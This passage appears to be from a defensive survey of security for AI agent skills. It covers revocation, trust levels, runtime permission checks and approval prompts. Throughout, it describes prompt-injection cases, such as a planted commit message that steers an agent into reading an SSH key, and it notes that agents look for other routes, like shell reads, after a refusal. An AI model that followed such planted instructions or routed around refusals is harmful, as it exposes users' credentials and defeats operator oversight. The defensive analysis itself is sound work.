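A registry that just lists GitHub addresses can only delete entries. Larger registries have more options, but *Skills registry threat models* reports that several treat withdrawing a version, removing a skill and banning an account as one operation. If an attacker steals example-org's password and publishes a malicious version 1.2.1 of a skill, the registry should withdraw that version. A ban would also hide version 1.2.0 and all of example-org's other skills, which the attacker didn't change.

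A runtime can check a revocation list, which names releases or signers that should no longer be trusted, and disable any installed copies it covers. If the runtime cannot reach the list, it must either load the skill anyway, which lets an attacker defeat the revocation by blocking the connection, or refuse, which means a server failure disables every skill at once. Short-lived approvals partly solve this problem because they expire unless someone renews them.

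Revoking a skill in the middle of a session is harder still, and Metere leaves it as an open problem. He wants the runtime to evict the skill the next time it tries to act instead of letting it finish. But the skill's instructions are already in the model's context, and the model may keep following them after the runtime has unloaded the files. Ending the session is safer but loses any unfinished work. Even then, the runtime can't retrieve a token that publish.py has already sent, so the developer has to replace it.

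People can only do that if they know what the skill had access to. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, describes a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier reports that the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension ran, whether it had changed since installation or whether disabling it stopped it.

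Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to show from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. He also wants a kill switch that stops an extension from running, a published time limit for removing abusive extensions, and notices to affected users. Marketplaces would publish how long they typically take to disable an extension, with logs that an independent reviewer could sample. He suggests governments could bring this about through consumer protection law and the contracts under which public bodies buy software.

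The kill switch and the notices address the weakness of simple delisting. It is harder to make a marketplace responsible for the records, because skills.sh can record that someone downloaded the release-notes skill, but only the runtime can record which files the skill opened and what it sent. A marketplace could answer all four of Bouzoukas's questions only if every runtime reported its activity, which would give the marketplace a detailed account of its users' work. It would be better for the operator to keep the activity log and include the hash of every skill loaded in each session. The marketplace could then publish the hashes of malicious releases, and operators could search their own logs for them.

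## Trust levels: what they grade and who may assign them

Instead of accepting a skill outright or removing it, a runtime can give it a trust level, which determines how much the skill may do without asking. Different systems use the same words for different levels of trust. In the skill loader Kernex, "verified" means that a skill comes from an organisation on a list. At NVIDIA, it means that the skill has passed through the company's pipeline, and in Zeph, it means that the user has approved a skill from a known source. An operator who copies a level from one system to another can therefore give code from a stranger more access than anyone intended.

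The shared vocabulary covers three scales, which grade where a skill came from, how much of it the agent may load or run, and what anyone knows about its behaviour. The release-notes skill could be at the top of one scale and the bottom of another at the same time.

### Where the skill came from

Kernex 0.4.0 grades origin. Its four levels are:

| Level | Definition | Must the user approve? | Warnings about risky permissions |
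|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | From anthropics, kernex-dev, modelcontextprotocol or an organisation the user has added | Yes, although a comment in the code says approval can be automatic | No |
| Community | Listed on skills.sh, by a community author | Yes | Yes |
| Local | Created by the user, in a local folder | No | No |
| Untrusted | Unknown source and unverified author | Yes | Yes |

A function assigns the level from the text of the source address alone. If the text is empty or starts with `/` or `~`, the skill is Local. Otherwise the function compares whatever comes before the first slash with the list of trusted organisations. If there is no match but the text contains `skills.sh` anywhere, the skill is Community. Any other skill is Untrusted.

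The function never opens the skill's folder, so it cannot determine who created a local skill. If a colleague sends a malicious skill as a zip file and the user unpacks it, the function rates it Local because of its path, and the skill needs no approval. The text matching also makes small errors. The function rates the full address `https://github.com/anthropics/skills` Untrusted because it starts with `https:`, but rates a stranger's repository called `skills.sh-tools` Community.

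Still, an origin level is cheap, and it is available when a skill arrives, before anyone has had time to read it.

### How much the agent may load or run

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent skills from February 2026, propose four tiers of access:

1. Metadata only: the agent sees the skill's name and description.
2. Instruction access: the agent also loads the instructions, which can influence its reasoning, but the skill may not act.
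3. Supervised execution: the skill can call tools and run code, but either the user approves each action or a sandbox restricts it.
4. Autonomous execution: the skill acts without approval for each action, within permissions that the operator set beforehand and under monitoring.

The first two tiers resemble the loading stages of the skill format, but those stages exist to save tokens. An agent goes through them for any skill it uses, whatever the skill's trust level.

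Tier 2 is hard to enforce. Once the release-notes instructions are in the model's context, the model can start on step 1 and run git with the agent's ordinary access. Jiang and colleagues accept that the tier isolates a skill only if the runtime blocks tools while the instructions load and requires separate approval for any execution. Tier 1 also carries some risk because a description can contain text written to persuade the agent to load the skill at a higher tier, so they want the runtime to control every change of tier and ignore claims in the skill's metadata.

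The levels in Zeph 0.19.0 also grade access. A Trusted or Verified skill can use every tool, a Quarantined skill can use only a read-only subset, and a Blocked skill can use none. The default is Quarantined. Zeph stores the source in a separate field, so a skill from a familiar address can still be Quarantined until somebody reviews it.

An access level records a decision, so two operators with the same evidence about the release-notes skill can reasonably choose different levels, for example because one works on a public project and the other on a bank's internal code.

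### What anyone knows about its behaviour

Metere's trust schema grades evidence. Each manifest has a verification level with one of four values:

| Level | What the level means |
|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | Nobody has established anything about the skill's behaviour. This is the default, even for a skill with a valid signature. |
| DECLARED | A signer on the operator's list has examined the skill and attests that its side effects stay within the capabilities it declares. |
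| TESTED | The skill has a declaration and has also passed test runs in which its logged actions matched the changes that the tester observed. |
| FORMAL | An analysis tool has produced a proof, which a program can check, that the skill's behaviour stays within the declared capabilities. |

DECLARED rests on the signer's professional reputation. The schema does not specify how thorough the examination must be, so the level could stand for a week-long audit or a ten-minute read of SKILL.md. FORMAL is aspirational for now, but Metere included it because adding a value later would require a new version of the manifest format.

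A higher level reduces how often the runtime asks a person, under rules that the next section covers.

### Comparing the log with what happened

TESTED depends on a check that Metere calls the biconditional, because it has to hold in both directions. It works like this:

1. Before a run, the tester records the state of a fixed set of objects. In Metere's own experiments these are small files, and the tester stores a hash of each.
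2. During the run, the runtime logs every irreversible action: the request, the decision to approve or deny it, and whether it succeeded.
3. After the run, the tester compares the objects with their earlier state. The differences form the collection O, the observed changes.
4. From the log, the tester takes the collection L, the irreversible actions that the runtime recorded as approved and successfully executed.
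5. The run passes if O and L contain the same pairs of operation and target, each the same number of times.

```text
pass  ⇔  pairs(O) = pairs(L)
where pairs(X) lists the (operation, target) of every item in X
```

Suppose publish.py edits CHANGELOG.md with approval and also installs a git hook without approval. O then contains two writes and L contains only one, so the run fails. The run also fails if the log lists a write to CHANGELOG.md that never reached the disk, or if the runtime approved a change to one file and the change was made to another.

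The check means little if the agents behave well, so Metere runs it with a group of agents whose instructions encourage damage. One is told to delete old files, one to merge files, one to mark records as audited, and one to support whichever destructive action is under discussion. A skill receives TESTED only if the check passes in every round.

To apply this to the release-notes skill, the tester has to set up a test copy of api.example.com and include its contents in the recorded state. Publishing an entry changes no local file, so without the test copy the log would contain an action with no matching change, and the skill would fail. Reversible edits cause the opposite problem because L contains only irreversible actions. If the runtime commits an edit to CHANGELOG.md from its own buffer, the edit is unexplained under a literal reading of the definition. Metere's file experiment avoids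 this because its agents only read files and make irreversible writes.

#### Harm that passes the check

The comparison covers only the operation and its target. If publish.py sends the entire git history to api.example.com instead of one changelog entry, the log and the test server both show one post to that host. The skill has stayed within its declared permissions, and it passes. Metere acknowledges this gap and lists others. The check cannot detect an agent that reads data and leaks it through a channel outside both the log and the recorded objects. It can also give a wrong result if somebody else changes the same objects during the run.

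A more basic limit is that the check compares actions with approvals but does not assess whether the approvals were sensible. In the file experiment, the runtime approved every irreversible request, so an agent that deleted all the files would have passed, provided the log listed each deletion. The check therefore mostly tests the runtime, and Metere likewise describes it as showing whether the gate worked. An operator learns something about the skill from it mainly when one of the skill's scripts bypasses the runtime.

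#### Results so far

Metere varied the number of files, agents and rounds in 27 combinations and ran each one 200 times under each of five conditions, for 27,000 runs in total. The check raised no false alarms in clean runs and caught all the faults he had planted. These faults were of four kinds, exactly the ones that the definition rules out, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program implements the definition correctly.

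In the second experiment, models from ten families wrote 9,724 requests aimed at Discord and Telegram, about half of them adversarial. The open-source version of the runtime, which combines the check with its log and a scanner for data leaks, caught 76.3% of the adversarial requests with no false alarms. Metere says the models failed to make the rest harmful, producing requests such as refusals, malformed requests and requests that specified a harmless operation and target. The last group could include harmful content sent to a permitted target, which the check cannot detect.

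Neither experiment takes a third-party skill from UNVERIFIED to TESTED, so nobody yet knows how many real skills would pass or how much work the preparation would take. Metere, who is affiliated with Enclawed, LLC, was also evaluating his own design. He drew the schema from enclawed, an open-source framework that also served as the reference implementation.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Origin (Kernex) | Access (Jiang and colleagues) | Evidence (Metere) |
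|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed release from a famous publisher | Verified, if the organisation is on the list | Tier 1 if the operator treats it as untrusted, though good provenance supports a higher tier | UNVERIFIED |
| Well-tested skill by an anonymous author | Untrusted, or Community through skills.sh | Weak provenance counts against a higher tier | TESTED, if an authorised signer attests it |
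| Harmless skill with wide permissions | Depends only on the source | Any tier | Any level |
| Skill that the agent wrote itself | Local | Tier 1, if the operator treats it as untrusted | UNVERIFIED |

An origin level misleads most for the famous publisher's release. Kernex hides its warnings about sensitive files and secrets for Verified skills, even though nobody has read the new version. A good reputation makes deliberate malice less likely, but it does little against a careless error or a stolen account, as the compromised Red Hat packages showed in June. The label UNVERIFIED describes the evidence correctly. An operator who knows the publisher could still put the release at Tier 3 on the first day, since a person or a sandbox would stand between the skill and any damage.

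A reviewer can assess the anonymous author's skill without knowing who wrote it, because findings about a fixed set of files don't depend on their author. In Metere's design the signer can be the reviewer, so the author can stay anonymous. But the next release starts again at UNVERIFIED, and if it contains a suspicious change, there is no known publisher to question. An anonymous author also risks little by writing a skill that behaves well in tests but misbehaves on a certain date, which is a good reason to insist that someone reads the code.

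None of the scales measures how much damage a skill could do. The levels above UNVERIFIED in Metere's schema compare a skill's behaviour with its declaration, and a skill that declares every capability cannot exceed its declaration. A publisher could therefore make a declaration easier to attest, or even to prove formally, by requesting more capabilities. If a harmless backup skill can read the user's entire home directory, its good record would not help if an instruction planted in one file told the agent to send the others elsewhere. The operator's policy has to limit permissions separately, whatever the skill's level.

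If an agent writes a skill and saves it under the user's home directory, Kernex gives it full trust without asking for confirmation, because the path looks local. But the agent may have written the skill after reading a malicious web page. For this reason, Metere counts the agent among the adversaries. A skill that an agent writes in error or under someone else's influence can do as much harm as an attacker's, so it needs verification before the next session.

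Agents also write mediocre skills. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 percentage points. The benchmark had not been peer reviewed, and it tested models that have since been replaced, so the second figure may be out of date. Self-written skills did better where the environment could confirm that they worked. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, adds a skill to its library only after the skill has succeeded in the game.

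That kind of confirmation shows that a skill is useful, but a useful skill can still leak data. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, argues that a system that creates and changes skills automatically must also audit those steps automatically. It calls for a log of every addition, refinement, merger, split and removal. A reviewer who finds a bad line in a skill could then trace it to the change that introduced it.

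### Promotion through use

Jiang and colleagues would let a skill move from Tier 3 to Tier 4, which gives it more access, after it has behaved reliably over several uses. A single safety violation should move it back down. Metere forbids any increase in a skill's level during a session.

The case for promotion is that real use covers things no test suite does, such as the operator's own repositories and odd commit messages. Promotion also reduces unnecessary approval prompts. After the release-notes skill has published forty correct entries, the forty-first prompt adds little, and people who see too many prompts approve them without reading.

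The first argument against it is that a clean record proves little. If a skill has completed twenty runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the runs were typical, and an attacker can make sure they are not, as with the clones on skills.sh, which stayed harmless until users had installed them. Supervision can also distort the record. If a person approves a harmful action without reading the prompt, nobody logs a violation and the run counts in the skill's favour.

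Metere objects to letting the runtime raise trust levels during a session. By then the agent has read web pages, commit messages and other text from strangers, and that text could influence the decision. His runtime therefore fixes every level before it reads any outside input.

Jiang and colleagues do not require promotion to happen in the middle of a session, and Metere allows an operator to verify a skill again and sign a manifest with a higher level before the next start. An operator could follow both positions by treating forty clean runs as a reason to review the skill between sessions. The two positions still differ on whether a good record alone can raise a level.

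Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, take a middle position for agents inside companies. Their scale, like the survey's, grades access. At "shadow" a skill only drafts actions, and at "assist" a person approves each draft before it runs. At "autonomous-sampled" the skill acts while a person checks a sample, and at "full" it acts freely and people audit it afterwards. Only a person may raise the level, and agents cannot change it. A program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model may lower it after a serious failure.

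This is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves open how a skill's results should otherwise affect its level. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest measuring a pilot project mainly by time to full autonomy, checked against how often skills get worse or need rolling back. That measure could weaken the rule in practice, because a manager who has to report it will be tempted to promote skills early.

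Their division of powers nevertheless suits third-party skills, because wrongly demoting a skill causes some extra prompts, whereas wrongly promoting one can let it publish an access token. The record of use should be tied to a file hash, so that version 1.3.0 does not inherit the reputation of version 1.2.0.

An attacker could use automatic demotion to sabotage a skill. A planted commit message could lead the agent to attempt something forbidden while following the release-notes skill, and the skill would lose its trust level because of text its publisher didn't write. A person should be able to restore the level after reviewing the log.

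### Fixed categories or a score

Metere chose four fixed levels because he thinks a continuous score would let an agent argue its way into gradually wider permissions. Moving between levels requires a definite decision, which someone can audit later and revoke in one step.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* takes the other side. It describes an analysis tool called SkillFortify, which scores each skill from 0 to 1 using four signals:

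```text
T = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour
  + 0.2 × community  + 0.2 × history
```

Each signal also runs from 0 to 1. Provenance covers the author's identity and signature, and behaviour comes from analysing the skill without running it. Community combines usage, age, reported issues and reviews, while history reflects past vulnerabilities. If the skill depends on others, SkillFortify multiplies its score by the lowest of their scores. The resulting score halves about every 69 days until the next update.

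Skills range from anonymous uploads to signed packages with years of use, and the argument for a score is that a verdict of safe or unsafe discards most of that information. With a score, an operator can choose a threshold to suit the work or pick the higher-scoring of two similar skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* also proves that better evidence on any signal never lowers the score, so publishers are not penalized for signing a release or fixing a flaw.

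Adding the signals together lets a strong one make up for a missing one. Under SkillFortify's default weights, a famous publisher's release that fails the analysis badly and an unsigned skill by an anonymous author that passes it both score 0.7 if their other marks are perfect. An operator would want to treat these two very differently but couldn't distinguish them by score.

For decisions, SkillFortify converts the score into four levels:

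| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | L0, unsigned |
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | L1, signed |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | L2, community verified |
| 0.75 and above | L3, formally verified |

Both skills are graded L2, although one failed the behavioural analysis that L2 is supposed to include and the other lacks the signature that gives L1 its name. Because of the decay, a skill with a perfect score and no updates falls out of L3 after 29 days and reaches L0, "unsigned", after 139 days, even though its signature is intact. A new release ends the decay, so the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, can restore the lost points by releasing a trivial change.

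Publishers can also manipulate some of the inputs. Jiang and colleagues report that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub had nine vulnerabilities and owed its rank partly to 4,000 faked downloads. This is a better argument against scores than Metere's, because SkillFortify calculates its score from analysis and records, and an agent could raise its score only if it could change those.

A single number also hides differences between tasks. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies how to choose between agents, not skill packages, but its finding probably applies to skills too. The agent that was best at phone tasks was not the best at payments, so choosing by a global score sent some work to the wrong agent. The release-notes skill could similarly be reliable at drafting but not at publishing. Categories have the same weakness when one level covers the whole skill. They also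 have abrupt cutoffs, so two similar skills can get different levels.

Categories are a better basis for permissions than scores. The runtime has to allow each action, refuse it or ask, so a score would need thresholds anyway. A category can also require that several conditions all be met, for example a trusted signature, a review of these exact files and no failed analysis. Scores are more useful for deciding which of two hundred skills a security team should read first, where a mistake only wastes time.

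### Who may assign a level

Anyone can type `trust-level: tested` or `author: example-org` into a skill's frontmatter. Honest publishers have a reason to claim a high trust level, and malicious ones have a stronger reason. A signature proves that the publisher made the claim, not that the claim is true. The runtime can show the claim to a reviewer as something to check, but it should not relax any rule because of it. It can accept a publisher's request for a lower level, as it can accept other labels that call for caution.

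Metere puts the trust level in the manifest, so whether the level can be trusted depends on which levels the operator's list lets each signer attest. If example-org signs its own skill as TESTED without authority for that level, the skill does not load. But if the operator lists example-org with authority for TESTED, the publisher can grade its own skills. Operators should normally give publishers no authority above UNVERIFIED and leave the higher levels to reviewers.

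Larsen and Moghaddam keep the trust level in the skill's frontmatter. That can work in a company's own repository, where a check blocks agents from writing the field and the runtime reads it from a fixed, verified revision. A third-party skill arrives with its frontmatter already filled in, so the runtime would have to discard any trust level it contains. Storing the level in a database outside the skill's folder, as Zeph does, is safer for such skills.

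The three scales need different people to assign them:

| Party | Origin | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Supplies a signature and source | May only make a claim | May ask for less |
| Reviewer chosen by the operator | May confirm it | Assigns a level to exact files, up to an agreed limit | May recommend a tier |
| Runtime | Checks the signature against the operator's list | Rejects claims beyond a signer's authority | May lower the tier after a violation |
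| Agent | No say | No say | No say |
| Operator | Chooses which publishers to recognise | Chooses reviewers and their limits | Sets and raises the tier |

A registry that puts a "verified" badge on a listing is acting as a reviewer. An operator should give the badge weight only if they have chosen to rely on that registry, know what its staff or scanners examine, and can match the badge to the hash of the installed files.

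## How a runtime decides whether a skill may act without asking

A trust level has an effect only when the runtime checks it. At startup, the runtime uses the manifest to decide whether to load the skill. Later, each time the model tries to run a command or open a file, the runtime decides whether to allow the call, ask a person or refuse.

### Seven checks before a skill loads

Metere gives seven checks, which the runtime performs in this order:

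1. It reads the manifest and rejects it if a mandatory field is missing or an unknown field appears.
2. It looks up the signer in the operator's list of trusted signers.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's files.
4. It compares the skill's classification label with the highest label that the signer may sign.
5. It compares the same label with the clearance of the operator running the agent.
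6. It confirms that the signer has the authority to attest the trust level in the manifest.
7. It registers the declared capabilities, together with the trust level, with the part of the runtime that will check each call.

If a check fails, the runtime records the failure and doesn't load the skill. After startup, no more skills can load until the next restart.

The labels in checks 4 and 5 come from a 1970s model for handling classified documents. Each label has a rank, a set of compartments and limits on who may receive the material. For example, a company could label its release-notes skill "internal, engineering". A signer with only public clearance couldn't sign it, and a contractor with the same clearance couldn't load it. A small team that treats all its data alike could give everything the same label, and both checks would always succeed.

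Check 2 would exclude the most skills. Even an UNVERIFIED skill needs a signature from someone on the operator's list, so hardly anything on a public registry would load until the operator signed it with their own key. Signing each skill takes work, but it means somebody has decided to admit those exact files.

The list also omits the version number comparison that Metere requires elsewhere to stop an attacker from serving an old release. A developer who implemented only the seven steps would leave the runtime open to that attack.

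### What happens at each call

A loaded skill still can't act by itself. Its instructions lead the model to request a tool call, and the runtime handles the call in seven steps:

1. **Identify the skill responsible.** This is easy if only one skill is loaded and the user has asked for nothing else.
2. **Translate the call into capabilities.** Running `python3 scripts/publish.py` requires permission to start Python, connect to api.example.com and publish. Only the first of these is visible in the command.
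3. **Check the grant**, which covers what the skill requested and the operator permits, minus any denials.
4. **Check whether the runtime can undo the action.**
5. **Apply the trust level.**
6. **Allow the call, ask a person or refuse.**
7. **Log the result**, including refusals.

Steps 3 to 6 amount to the rules below, where R is the skill's requests, P is the operator's policy and D is the denials. The runtime uses the first rule that applies.

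```text
needed = the capabilities that the call requires

needed includes something in D        → refuse
needed includes something outside R   → refuse
needed includes something outside P   → ask
the runtime can undo the whole call   → run
the skill is UNVERIFIED               → ask
anything else                         → run
```

Reads count as calls that the runtime can undo, because they change nothing. The second rule, on undeclared actions, is open to dispute.

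Denials come first so that no later approval can override them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses a similar order. It runs the operator's hooks, then checks deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules, and finally calls an approval function that an application's developer can supply. A matching deny rule stops a call even if a hook has approved it. Developers should put any check for each skill in a hook, because calls that an allow rule has approved never reach the approval function.

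When an irreversible call needs a decision, Metere's runtime consults a component called a broker. The broker can refuse everything, follow a policy file that the model cannot reach, query a remote service, or ask a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the default is to refuse, so an UNVERIFIED release-notes skill that runs overnight would not publish anything.

The runtime logs the request, the decision and the outcome separately, under one identifier:

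```text
# Illustrative
request   418  publish(api.example.com)   skill sha256:71b3f8...
decision  418  approve                    by: operator-policy
executed  418  ok
```

Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, so anyone who checks the log can detect a deleted or altered entry. The skill's hash, which Metere's format lacks, lets people search the log by release.

### The release-notes skill, call by call

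Suppose the release-notes skill declares that it uses git, edits CHANGELOG.md and publishes through api.example.com. The operator permits all three, and no other skill is loaded. In each run, the skill makes one git call, edits CHANGELOG.md through the runtime's undo buffer and makes one publishing call. An instruction planted in a commit message also leads the agent to try to read the developer's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers.

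The table assumes that starting a program counts as irreversible. Metere doesn't classify it explicitly, but the runtime cannot undo whatever a program might do, and his guidelines require one fixed classification for each capability. `git log` therefore gets the same treatment as a command that deletes the repository. The table also assumes that the runtime asks once per call and doesn't remember earlier answers.

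| Call | UNVERIFIED | DECLARED | TESTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `git log` | Ask | Run | Run, then compare with the log |
| Edit CHANGELOG.md through the buffer | Run | Run | Run |
| Publish through api.example.com | Ask | Run | Run, then compare with the log |
| Read the SSH key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Prompts in ten runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The count of 20 prompts depends heavily on the assumption about programs. If the runtime recognised `git log` as harmless, as Claude Code does, ten prompts would remain. If the skill also ran `git describe` to find the last tag, there would be 30.

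The changelog edit never causes a prompt, but the runtime has to commit it from the buffer before publish.py reads the changelog from disk. Otherwise, the script will read the old text. If the edit may need to be undone later, the runtime also has to keep a copy of the old file.

TESTED causes no more prompts than DECLARED, but between rounds the runtime again compares its log with the recorded objects and ends the session if they don't match. Taken literally, this rule would end the session after the first `git log`, because the log would contain an irreversible action that changed nothing. As in testing, publishing would fail too unless the runtime could inspect api.example.com. An operator would have to limit the comparison to actions that should change a recorded object.

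Removing all 20 prompts is also a large step to take on one signer's word. At DECLARED, the skill can publish under the developer's name while nobody is watching. Metere fixes the effect of each level, but the operator could leave publishing out of P in step 3. Git would then run without prompts, and the developer would use the ten remaining prompts to confirm whether the release notes are ready, which is information the runtime doesn't have.

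### Calls that the manifest does not mention

Under the table, the runtime refuses access to the SSH key because the skill never declared it. Metere's two rules for undeclared actions conflict here. Under one, the runtime refuses them, and under the other, it may ask a person. The second rule may not produce a prompt for a read, because Metere's approval procedure stops only irreversible calls and his file experiment lets reads run without approval. If a developer implemented only the approval procedure, an UNVERIFIED skill could read an SSH key without anyone being told.

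Pan and colleagues also describe SkillGuard in two ways that seem to conflict. In their description of access control, the user decides whether a skill may use a capability it hasn't declared, but in their description of enforcement, SkillGuard blocks every action that has no matching permission entry. Both could be true if the user's approval creates the missing entry, since approvals do add entries to the session's list. In the experiments, however, SkillGuard blocked undeclared actions without asking the user, so the results don't show what would happen if users had to decide.

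A runtime that refuses undeclared calls breaks legitimate skills whose manifests are incomplete. Most of the `allowed-tools` declarations that Pandey and colleagues examined omitted something, including 88% of those on ClawHub and 31% of those on SkillsMP. Publishers would probably write declarations more carefully if omissions made their skills fail.

An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after someone denies a request. In Pan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Codex tended to make a new plan after a refusal, and its average run took 92% longer with SkillGuard. Claude Code more often stopped, and its runs became 43% shorter. If the runtime refuses to open the SSH key with the file-reading tool, the agent may try `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` in the shell, so the rule has to cover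 both routes.

Asking the user about an undeclared call lets more legitimate work continue, but it weakens the manifest. A publisher could leave SSH keys off the manifest to get through a review, then rely on the user to approve the request mid-task. At DECLARED, a signer has attested that the skill stays within its manifest. An undeclared call means the attestation was wrong, the agent made a mistake, or someone misled the agent. In each case, the operator should investigate before allowing the call.

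Refusing is the better default for a third-party skill. The runtime can log what it refused, and the operator can decide between sessions whether the skill needs a wider grant. Asking makes more sense for publishers who are testing their own skills and still finding out what to declare.

### Finding the skill behind a call

While using a release-notes skill, the user may ask for something outside its purpose, such as copying the finished notes to a server over SSH. The runtime shouldn't refuse this just because the skill's manifest doesn't mention SSH. But the user's request and the skill's instructions are in the same context, and a tool call doesn't record which of them prompted it.

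Several loaded skills make this harder. Suppose the developer also has a deployment skill that may run git and read the SSH key. There are at least three ways to combine the permissions:

| Rule | What the release-notes instructions can cause without a prompt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all grants | Git, changelog edits, publishing and reading the SSH key | Each skill can use the other's permissions |
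| Use only what the grants share | Git | More prompts with each added skill |
| Run each skill in its own agent | Git, changelog edits and publishing | More setup, and less shared context |

SkillGuard's approach is close to the first rule. It keeps one list of permissions for the session, and each loaded skill adds to it. Each entry can record which skill it came from, but SkillGuard checks an action against the whole list. An agent following the planted commit message could therefore use the deployment skill's permission to read the key.

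Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, take the second approach in a system called SIGIL. If T₁ to Tₙ are the tools that the loaded skills declare, SIGIL computes:

```text
default = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ
ask     = (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ) \ default
```

The default tools need no further approval if the user is authorised to use them. The user must explicitly authorise every other declared tool. SIGIL treats access to data the same way. In the example, reading the SSH key would cause a prompt, but so would editing the changelog. If the developer added a third skill that declares only a spelling checker, the default set would be empty and even git would need approval. Adding a skill can never widen the default set, so the method is safe, but a developer with a dozen varied skills would see almost as many prompts as if none had a manifest.

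The third approach attaches permissions to the agent that uses a skill instead of to the skill itself, a distinction made in *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026). Claude Code's subagents, which are helper agents with their own context, can start with particular skills and have separate tool permissions. If a subagent has only the release-notes skill, the runtime can attribute all of its calls to that skill without guessing. The operator still has to check the permission mode, because a subagent inherits `bypassPermissions` from the main session.

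One skill can influence another through the text it produces, even when attribution is correct. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes cases where a skill's audit result makes a later, risky action look legitimate, or where the agent treats a finding as an authorisation. For example, a proofreading skill might report that the release notes are "approved", and the agent might then publish them. The runtime should accept approvals only from its own broker. When several skills share a context, it should also apply the lowest trust level among them, because text from the least trusted skill could have prompted any of the calls.

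### Enforcement outside the model

The permission checks have to run in software that the skill's text cannot influence. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a skill's instructions enter the context with the same standing as the system prompt (the agent's basic instructions) and without being marked as untrusted. If the permission rules are only sentences in the context, a malicious skill can tell the model to ignore them. SIGIL puts its list of permitted actions in the model's context along with the skill, so another component still needs to check the calls.

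*RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes that an attacker can write every byte of a skill and can therefore steer the agent and any other model that reads it. It also assumes that the attacker can't change the task and limits that the host set beforehand, the checking code, or what a proxy outside the agent observes. All outgoing connections pass through that proxy.

By this standard, part of SkillGuard is still exposed. Its main checks run in hooks, outside the model, before each tool call, but it relies on a second model to predict which permissions shell commands need. The attacker could try to mislead that model with a comment in publish.py claiming that the script needs no network access. Pan and colleagues make the second model read-only, so it can't cause damage directly, but it can still predict the wrong permissions. With all of SkillGuard's checks switched on, agents used 24.7% more tokens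 on average.

Child processes are another reason to enforce limits at a lower level, because publish.py can open the SSH key without another tool call. The "Refuse" in the table therefore holds only if the operating system also limits Python and every program it starts. grith adds that a skill's restrictions must apply before any general list of trusted paths, or an attacker could hide in the most familiar locations.

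Those locations include the agent's own settings. According to grith, its standard profiles trust the folders where Claude and Codex keep their files, so an agent can change skills stored there without a separate decision. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns about files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which agents read at the start of each session. A skill that can write to these files can affect later sessions that don't use the skill. Operators should not give any third-party skill permission to write to them.

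### Whether people read the prompts

Metere argues for verification because, in his view, people who face a prompt for every irreversible call will approve them all without reading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues as evidence that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown during installation. But those screens appeared once per app, so the study shows that people overlook lists of permissions, not that they stop paying attention after repeated prompts.

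More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, and these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

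Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This supports Metere's premise, but repetition explains only part of the problem, since more than four in five testers approved the command even when it came early. The testers also had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own projects. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

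Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that poor information is also part of the problem. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in about 20 minutes. They had little time to grow tired and could expect to find something wrong. They still approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
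|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first row to the third is large. But more informative prompts take longer. At these speeds, the 20 prompts for the UNVERIFIED release-notes skill would take about five minutes with the short description and eleven with the most helpful version. People will put up with the slower prompts only if they are rare.

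The prompt for `python3 scripts/publish.py` doesn't show what the script will send. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. Automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, contributed to 80. A better prompt would show the changelog entry, its destination and the user's original request. The runtime should take these from its own records rather than from the model's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

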